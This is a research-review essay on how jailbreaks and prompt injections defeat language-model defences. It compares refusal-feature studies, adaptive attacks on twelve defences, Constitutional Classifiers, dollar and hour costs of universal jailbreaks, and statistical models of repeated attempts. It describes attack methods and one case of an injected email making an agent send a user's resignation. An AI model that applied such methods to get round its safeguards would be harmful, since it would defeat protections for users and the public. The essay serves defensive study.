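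Each layer of a language model produces a set of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that separates the two groups. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) calls this direction the refusal feature, because changing the activations along it can make a model refuse or comply.

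Yu and colleagues studied four jailbreak methods in three small open models. The methods look very different. One adds a computer-generated string that may read as nonsense, while another uses templates written by people. In every model, successful attacks from all four methods shifted the activations away from refusal. When the researchers reset the refusal feature to the value it usually has for the same harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

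They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal feature was missing from their activations. The training used plain requests and none of the four jailbreak methods, so it is a better test of transfer than training on known attacks. The table shows the attack success rate for each method before and after training.

| Jailbreak method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
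|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated string | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| Evolutionary search | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Templates written by people | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |

All twelve rates fell, most by more than half. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests had almost no effect on the two strongest attacks against Llama. The new method changed scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

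Many of the attacks that still succeeded got the model to switch to another language or an informal dialect. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature mostly from standard English, so they suggest using more varied text. Even a defence that uses no known jailbreaks can therefore fail on inputs unlike its training data.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more evidence that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They measured how each type changed a model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed a different type. In Vicuna 13B, an older open model, all the jailbreaks they tested had succeeded without the subtraction. With it, between 0% and 13% succeeded on average, depending on which type of jailbreak the subtracted change came from. When they subtracted a random change of the same size, 66% still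 succeeded.

The results were clearest for Qwen1.5 14B, on which almost no jailbreaks still worked. But the same intervention lowered that model's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points, so some of the protection may have come from disrupting the model more generally.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. They removed the part of each change related to harmfulness and repeated the experiment. In Vicuna 13B, the share of jailbreaks that still worked rose from 2% to 48%, so that part accounted for much of the protection in this model. In MPT 7B, the share rose only from 5% to 7%. The jailbreaks that reduced apparent harmfulness the most were also not the most successful. Making a request seem harmless is probably an important shared mechanism in most of these models, but not the only one.

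Some of this similarity is expected. A successful jailbreak has to prevent a refusal, so researchers who study only successful ones are likely to find weaker signs of refusal, however the attacks work. Two attacks could have the same effect but exploit different weaknesses. The training experiment by Yu and colleagues is stronger evidence because it tested whether protection carried over to other attacks.

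*Steering Beyond the Support* takes this approach further. It simulates many activation patterns that a jailbreak might produce, without using any examples of jailbreaks, and trains a system to move those activations back towards refusal. In tests on three models and six well-known families of jailbreaks, most of the jailbreaks' success rates were below 5%. However, an attacker who knows about the defence could try to produce activations that the simulation missed.

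### Evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found much less in common between attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and reported 10,800 attempts. (35 times 300 is 10,500, so the total probably also includes the 300 requests without an attack.)

They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. When the training data included every attack method, the main probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three.

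The probes did much worse on methods they had not seen. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods, left one at a time out of training, and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The probes transferred more reliably on one exception, a Mistral model. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

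A probe may do well by recognising the attack method. If role-play usually works on a model and coded requests usually fail, a probe that identifies role-play will often predict success correctly. It will then struggle with a method it has never seen, even if that method exploits the same weakness as role-play. However, when Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change the models' activations, the rate at which the models complied with harmful requests also changed. The probes had therefore found features that affect behaviour, even if not every attack shares those features.

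### How both findings could be true

The choice of models probably does not explain the disagreement. Kirch and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, which Yu and colleagues also studied, and Llama 3.2 3B, which Ball and colleagues also studied.

More likely, the studies addressed different questions. Ball and colleagues and Yu and colleagues looked at what successful jailbreaks have in common, while Kirch and colleagues looked at what separates successful attempts from failed ones. Suppose every jailbreak makes a request seem less harmful, but a coded request also fails if the model can't read the code. Making the model recognize the harm again could stop both coded and role-play attacks. But a probe trained to predict success on role-play attacks would not account for whether the model can read the code.

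If this is right, defences that strengthen a model's ability to recognise harm may transfer better to unseen attacks than detectors that learn which prompts tend to succeed. They would still need testing on unfamiliar languages and contexts, where the model may recognise harm less reliably.

This evidence is about jailbreaks and may not apply to prompt injections. An injected task can be harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email, so a model that recognises every harmful request could still carry it out. Ye and colleagues measured models' confusion about who wrote a piece of text, which may be the closest equivalent for prompt injections.

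PIPETTE partly addresses this by training the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. In He and colleagues' test of the chat-format attack against Qwen3-4B, reward-based training on PIPETTE's varied attacks cut the success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%, and adding the check lowered it to 2.4%. Because so few attacks still succeeded after the reward-based training, the test could not show whether the check would help much against a strategy that the training attacks did not cover.

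## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence

An attacker whose first attempt fails can change the attack and try again. In tests that allow this, nearly every learned defence lets some attacks through, but some defences make attackers work much harder than others. The protection users get from that extra work depends on how many attackers switch strategies when their old ones stop working, and on how quickly developers respond.

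### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four kinds. Some add instructions or markers to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside data. Some train the model on attacks, and some screen text with a detector. Others run a hidden check, such as asking a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the data, and treat failure as a sign of an injection.

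The table shows the share of tasks that the adaptive attacks broke. For defences that work with several models, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
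| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Detector | Model Armor | 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 89% |

Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues found that a static attack had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

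The 1% figure makes these two defences look more effective than they are, though. It matches the result for Spotlighting on a model already trained against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded on 28% of tasks with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defence did little even against an old attack.

GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The static attack never worked on it, and the adaptive attack succeeded on 75% of tasks with no added defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget to do much better.

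Knowing how a defence works helped the attacker but was not essential. When MELON protected Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded on 76% of tasks without knowledge of the defence and on 95% with full knowledge.

### Defences trained on existing attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign are the defences most relevant to the case for blocking common strategies, because their designers trained models on existing attacks hoping that the protection would extend to new ones. Under adaptive attack, Circuit Breakers failed on 100% of harmful requests, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign failed on 96% of tasks, although its designers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

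Nasr and colleagues conclude that these defences offer essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. They point out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way, and that only training that kept searching for new attacks gave real protection. PIPETTE trained agents on deliberately varied attacks, and iterative attackers succeeded on at most 10% of tasks, but those attackers had far fewer resources than the ones in Nasr and colleagues' study.

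Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the successful attacks their search tool produced. This was an informal impression, but it suggests that attackers can often beat a defence by finding a variant of a known strategy that works against it. That is evidence against the second premise, that blocking a strategy also blocks its variants. The impression is more encouraging for developers who want to train against a wide range of strategies, since the number they need to cover may be manageable.

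### How many attempts the attacks needed

Part of the gap between 2% and 96% comes from the number of attempts. The static test used one fixed template, while the adaptive attacker could query the system up to 800 times per task. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of breaking a task within about 34 attempts. Against Meta SecAlign, the median successful attack took 37 queries.

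Sending the static attack 37 times would probably not work as well, because a fixed text tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and did not measure the resources an attacker would need, but their query counts give a rough idea. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B and for Meta SecAlign, the same model after training to resist prompt injections.

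| Model and added defence | Tasks broken within 800 queries | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| Meta SecAlign | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign with PIGuard | 64% | 93 | 38% |

Training more than doubled the number of queries an attacker typically needed, and adding a detector more than doubled it again. The detector also stopped the attacker from breaking about a third of the tasks. However, the detector roughly halved the share of user tasks the agent completed. Also, 93 queries is not many for someone with automated tools.

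Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. Participants and the search tool both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Participants collectively succeeded on all 29, and the tool succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each combination and the tool had only one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

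Most individual submissions failed. With MELON, for example, the success rate per submission against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But the rate was higher with Spotlighting than without it for four of the six models. Spotlighting may not have caused the increase, because the contest tested it on only one task and participants' skill and effort varied.

### Classifiers that judge content

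A developer can avoid some of this contest by looking for harmful content rather than attack strategies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic first writes rules about what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of both, and Anthropic trains two detectors on them. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it.

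An attacker with a new strategy still has to get a harmful answer past the second detector. The system also takes some account of strategies, since its training data included examples rewritten with known jailbreak techniques and its input detector learned to block attempts to set up a coded conversation.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a subject. According to Anthropic, 183 people took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

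That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. A more practical version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later attacks that got around this design by splitting up a harmful request or disguising the answer, so that neither detector recognised the harm. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

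The main change was to judge each answer together with the question. The table compares four versions of the system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and a universal jailbreak gets detailed answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
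| Separate input and output detectors | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One detector for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap detector, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final version uses the protected model's activations for the first check. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about 3.5% as much extra computing power as the first system in the table.

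The evidence that the third system is more secure is less certain than the table suggests. If testers had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the first system, they would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different questions and rewards. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

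Anthropic says that internal and outside teams, including the UK and US governments, spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its 2026 launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Judging content works best when harmful requests look different from harmless ones. In cybersecurity they often look alike, because defenders also need to find flaws and test exploits. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests in this area so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Judging content also does little against prompt injections that ask for something harmless in itself.

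### Measuring robustness in hours and dollars

If nearly every defence can fail, how much work an attacker has to do is more informative than whether an attack can succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares these times for biological misuse requests on two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

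The tester broke the first system quickly because a publicly known attack still worked, but had to develop a new attack for the second. This is some of the best evidence for dealing with known attacks first, because it suggests that doing so can raise the effort needed from a few minutes of copying to a day of specialist work. However, the comparison covers only two systems, and the developers had added several layers of defence.

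Such gains can be confined to one subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. By the time of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

Hours of testing are a rough measure of robustness because attackers differ so much in skill. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. The person who found it needed only 30 hours. A defence that has withstood thousands of hours of attacks from many people may therefore fail much sooner against a more skilled attacker.

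FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the cost in dollars instead. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and used it on four leading models in July. They looked for attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
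|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These figures depend on how the researchers count jailbreaks. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and finds 100 jailbreaks. The average cost is $100, but if all 100 are small variations on one idea, an attacker might have to spend much more than $100 to find the first. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one.

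The test mainly measures resistance to known techniques in new combinations. The two strongest models withstood all of them, which shows that a developer can defend against a large set of common attacks. But the estimates are based on an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

A new method can also make an expensive attack cheap. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the first fully automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Human testers had spent over 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers, with only one complete success. The automated attack cost about $330 to run.

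That price doesn't include months of research. Even with AISI's help, an expert at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. It also took about 660,000 queries, on accounts the company had agreed not to ban. An ordinary attacker would face much higher costs at first, but if someone released a working tool, later users could skip most of the research.

### Hardening agents continuously

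OpenAI expects its browsing agent to face new attacks and tries to find them before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that learns by trial and error to attack the agent. The model drafts an injection, tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would respond, and revises it several times before making a final attempt.

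In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trains the agent to resist them and updates other safeguards, such as monitoring. One of these updates had reached all Atlas users by December 2025. OpenAI can also feed attacks it sees in real use into the same process.

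This is closer to the continual search that worked for image classifiers than a fixed training set is. OpenAI also has an advantage over outsiders because its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. Unlike the search tool in the twelve-defence test, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

The post gives no success rates from before or after the updates, so readers can't judge how much safer the agent became. OpenAI says prompt injection will probably never be fully solved and describes its aim as making attacks more difficult and costly.

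*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi and colleagues, May 2025) describes a similar programme at Google, which repeatedly tests versions of Gemini with adaptive attacks. Five months later, Nasr and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro without any added defence. They succeeded on every task, with a median of 13 queries. A model can therefore still be easy to break after its developer has run adaptive tests on it, although this result does not show how much worse the model would have been without them.

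### The 80% example with switching

In the earlier example, three common strategies made up 80% of attempts, and a defence cut their success rate from 20% to 1%. As long as no attackers switched strategies, the overall success rate fell from 20% to 4.8%.

Now suppose that half of the attackers who used the common strategies switch to others that still succeed 20% of the time. The total has three parts:

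- The 40% of attempts that stay with the old strategies contribute 0.4 × 1% = 0.4%.
- The 40% that switch contribute 0.4 × 20% = 8%.
- The 20% that always used other strategies contribute 0.2 × 20% = 4%.

If a share σ of these attackers switch, the overall success rate is 4.8% + 15.2% × σ. If half of them switch, the rate is 12.4% and half of the improvement is gone. If they all switch, the rate returns to 20%, the same as without the defence.

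The result also depends on how well the new strategies work.

| Share of affected attackers who switch | New strategies succeed 5% of the time | 20% of the time | 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Half | 6.4% | 12.4% | 20.4% |
| All | 8.0% | 20.0% | 36.0% |

In the first column, the defence remains useful even if every attacker switches strategy. This is the likely outcome if attackers had already chosen the strategies that worked best. In the last column, the defence backfires by pushing attackers towards a more effective strategy. That could happen if they had been copying a familiar strategy without looking for alternatives, like the automated attacker that used one tactic almost every time against a fixed defender.

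Some attackers will give up instead of switching strategies. Suppose that before the defence, 200 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, and 800 of the 1,000 used common strategies. Attackers now switch to other strategies in 400 of those 800 attempts and abandon the other 400. The remaining 600 attempts produce 120 successes, still a 20% success rate. A developer who watched only this rate would think the defence had failed, even though it had prevented 80 successful attacks. Developers should therefore track the number of successful attacks as well as the rate.

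### What determines how many attackers switch

None of these studies measured how often real attackers switch, so any figure for σ is a guess. σ is probably high when attackers can easily find a working alternative. In the Gray Swan competition, 24 of the 27 strategies had similar success rates, which suggests that a skilled attacker who loses one has many others to choose from. But someone who copies a prompt from a forum may wait for the next one to appear.

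The speed at which a new attack spreads matters, as does the difficulty of inventing it. Anthropic considers this in its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. A technique gets the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. A separate score reflects the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack.

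Attackers can also switch models, and FAR.AI expects that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. By its July estimates, a person who could not break Claude Fable 5 for $14,000 could break Grok 4.5 for $58. Blocking an attack on one model may therefore protect that developer's product without preventing the harm.

Switching to a weaker model helps an attacker less if that model cannot do what the attacker needs. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay dangerous uses and give society time to prepare, even if they cannot prevent such uses forever. An attacker who wants a particular user's emails cannot choose the model, and has to get past whichever agent that user has chosen.

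Automated attackers are likely to make people switch strategies more often, because they make new attacks easier to find. Skilled people still did better in the twelve-defence test, but OpenAI's automated attacker has since found strategies that the company's human testers missed, and longer training made Gray Swan's Shade much more successful. OpenAI expects its attacker to improve as the underlying language models do, and other people's attackers should too.

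Automation also helps defenders, who can run the same kind of search first. They have better access to their own models, but they may miss attacks that an outsider would find with a different method. Limits on use can also slow outsiders down. An attack that takes hundreds of thousands of queries is much harder to develop if the provider looks for suspicious patterns across queries and bans the accounts responsible. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring because checking each exchange separately doesn't reveal that someone is testing the detector. Monitoring won't help with open models, which attackers can run on their own computers.

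### How quickly defenders can respond

Even if every attacker eventually switches, a defence can still help if new strategies don't work for long. Suppose attackers need three weeks to find each new strategy, and the developer blocks it one week after they start using it. The attackers then succeed 20% of the time for one week in four and 1% of the time for the other three, an average of 5.75%. If these attackers make 80% of attempts, and the other attempts still succeed 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 8.6%.

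If the times are reversed, so that attackers take one week to find a strategy and the developer takes three to block it, the overall rate is 16.2%. The ratio matters more than either time alone, so a developer can benefit as much from tripling the time attackers need to find a strategy as from blocking it three times faster. The calculation assumes that old strategies stay blocked and that attackers share a new one immediately.

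Retraining can be fast once the developer has examples. *Rapid Response* found that a detector could learn to block new versions of a jailbreak from a single example. In 2026, after someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour (Anthropic, 2026). Developers also have to check that an update does not block too many harmless requests, which adds to the delay.

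The developer may take longer to notice an attack than to retrain the model against it. An injection sent to thousands of inboxes gives the developer many chances to see it, while one aimed at a single company may go unreported. The developer may also learn only the wording that one attacker used, and the attacker could easily get around a fix that covers just that wording.

Some developers could improve their defences a lot without responding to new attacks any faster. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against each one. Some parts of its attacks came from public forums and took about fifteen minutes of web searching to find.

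## How likely rare strategies are and how much harm they could do

Blocking the common strategies removes most of the danger only if the rare ones do limited harm. The harm from a strategy depends on how often attackers use it, how often it succeeds and how much damage each success causes. Researchers can estimate the first two from limited data, but only under assumptions that attackers can easily break.

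### Estimating how often something new appears

A defender with a large collection of attacks may want to know how likely the next attack is to be of a kind that the collection lacks. The Good–Turing estimate gives a simple answer:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the n observations at random. It has an f₁/n chance of being the only one of its kind, and so of being new to someone who had seen only the others. The next observation should have about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same source.

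The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) illustrates it with Shakespeare's vocabulary. Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, and 14,376 of them appear only once, which suggests that he knew many more words that he never used.

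Among the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 144 templates appeared only once, so the estimate is 144/15,387, or about 0.9%. Someone who found another 1,000 injections in the same way should expect about nine to use unfamiliar templates.

### Why 0.9% may be far too low

The estimate assumes that each injection is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. But website owners copy injections across their own pages, and each copy increases n without adding much information. If we count each of the ten most common templates once per host instead of once per copy, the total falls from 15,387 to 5,510, and four of the ten templates now count as seen once. The estimate becomes 148/5,510, or 2.7%. Counting the other templates this way could only raise it further.

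The estimate also applies only to the source of the data. Khodayari and colleagues found 283 templates in Common Crawl, and the 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan added 80 more. At least 2.4% of those injections therefore used a template missing from Common Crawl, whereas the Good–Turing estimate from Common Crawl alone would have been at most 1.5%. (A template seen only once in Common Crawl must either be one of the 144 or also appear in Censys or Shodan, so there can be at most 181 such templates among 12,075 injections.)

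The study missed any injections that contained none of its search phrases. The distribution of strategies can also change when attackers learn new methods or when a defence makes them switch.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of attack. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to machine-learning systems in use, treats this as a key step. Khodayari and colleagues also sorted the injections into eight techniques from earlier research. Each technique appeared many times, so f₁ and the estimated chance of a new technique are both zero. That estimate is meaningless because a list drawn up in advance has no place for a technique nobody has described.

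For the same reason, 0.9% is not an estimate of how often new strategies appear. The true rate could be lower, since many of the 144 rare templates probably use familiar strategies.

### What software testing suggests about the cost of new attacks

Software testers face a similar problem when they use fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of random or altered inputs to other software to try to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species, where a species might be a path through the program. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. The estimate is useful even if the fuzzer has found no flaws, because an input that exposes a new flaw will usually also make the program do something new.

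The estimate applies only to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018).

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how quickly new flaws become harder to find. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and calculated the effect of using more machines. Twice as many machines would find the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found in the same time could double the number of machines needed. At that rate, finding ten more flaws would take about a thousand times as many machines.

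If each input exposes flaw i with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding it within n inputs is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. This is close to zero when n is much smaller than 1/pᵢ and close to one when n is much larger. Doubling the number of inputs therefore mainly finds flaws about half as likely as the rarest ones found before. If there are roughly as many flaws in each twofold range of probability, each doubling finds about the same number of new ones.

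This seems encouraging for defenders who search first. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five flaws it finds. An attacker who then used the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another flaw.

An attacker with a better method might not need so many machines. Practitioners who responded to Böhme and Falk's results said that a smarter fuzzer could reduce the cost by orders of magnitude. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that the speed of well-coordinated fuzzers can grow faster than the number of machines, which might not fit the proposed law. In a mathematical model in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), a simple fuzzer stops finding flaws after a few months, while three more creative approaches are still finding them ten years later. If the same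 is true of language models, a developer whose search has stopped finding new attacks may have exhausted only that search method.

The estimates can also fail when the search learns from its results. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new parts of a program and build on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted such an estimator might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to make the software as safe as the estimate suggested.

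In iterative attacks on language models, the attacker similarly keeps whatever came close to succeeding and revises it. A low Good–Turing estimate from text found on web pages is therefore weak evidence about a determined attacker. However, fuzzers can often try thousands of inputs per second on the tester's own machines, whereas a company that hosts a model can limit queries and ban accounts.

### How repeated attempts change a small success rate

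A strategy that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.5%, that chance is 39% for 100 attempts and about 50% for 139.

This calculation assumes every request to the model is equally vulnerable. The table compares three cases, each with an average success rate of 0.5% per attempt.

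| How success varies between requests | Broken after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for every request | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% for one request in 10, zero for the rest | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 50% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. If every target had been equally vulnerable, Shade's 4.7% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 on the first attempt would have meant 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63.0%. The estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred, because by then most of the targets not yet broken are the difficult ones.

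The share of targets that held out fell from 66.4% to 37.0% as the number of attempts rose from ten to a hundred. If it fell by the same proportion with the next tenfold increase, about 21% would hold out after 1,000 attempts.

### Predicting success after many attempts

Testing every request thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the results from fewer attempts. If they simply put each request's measured success rate into the formula, a request that never succeeds in 100 attempts counts as completely safe, even if its true success rate is one in 500.

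Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by assuming that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. After many attempts, the share of requests that still hold out is then roughly

C × k^(−α)

where C and α depend on the spread of success rates. If α is 0.5 and 40% of requests hold out after 100 attempts, about 12.6% hold out after 1,000. If every request had been equally vulnerable, only about 0.01% would.

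Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods and two models. Predictions based on 100 attempts per request differed from the actual success rate after 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The obvious method's predictions were nearly always too low. In one test it predicted that 77% of requests would succeed, but 93% did.

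The ranking of strategies also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse on the first attempt than one that adds a computer-generated ending to the request. It did better by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack. A developer who ranked the two by first-attempt success would have prioritised the wrong one if attackers could keep trying.

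Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, the share that hold out falls slowly, as in the formula above. But if the attack has at least some minimum chance of success on every request, the share eventually falls exponentially:

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

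Here ν plays the same role as α, and μ increases with that minimum chance. For example, if every attempt has at least a 1% chance of success, μ is about 0.01. The last factor then cuts the share that hold out by about 63% over the first 100 attempts and by more than 99.99% over 1,000. Halder and colleagues saw this faster decline when they attacked a small Llama model, but not a stronger OpenAI model.

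Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of this account. In his tests of small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. He attributes the exponential decline to the limited size of the test sets. Once attackers have broken nearly all the requests, the result depends on the hardest one, and the chance that any one request remains unbroken always falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

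Biroli's formula was more accurate than the Beta model at predicting the results of 10,000 attempts from the results of 100. For two AI models, its predictions of the share of requests for which every attempt failed were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta model. If he is right that the exponent keeps rising, a formula with a fixed exponent will make an AI model look safer against long attacks than it is.

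The size of Biroli's success rates is less reliable than the shape of his curves. When people checked one model's responses, only 14% of those that his main automated judge had flagged as harmful were harmful, but the curves had a similar shape with stricter judging. Most of his tests also added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an attacker can't do to a model available only through a company's website or programming interface.

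All three studies assume that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failures may succeed much sooner than their formulas predict.

### Forecasting the most dangerous request

These formulas predict how many requests an attacker can break. A developer may worry more about the most dangerous request among the millions a model will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast this worst case from a small test.

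They had a model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For each question, they measured the probability of a particular harmful answer, even if the model would almost never give it. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of questions.

The forecast converts each probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 questions produces the harmful answer one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so one time in 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous of 10,000 questions would then be about one time in 15,000.

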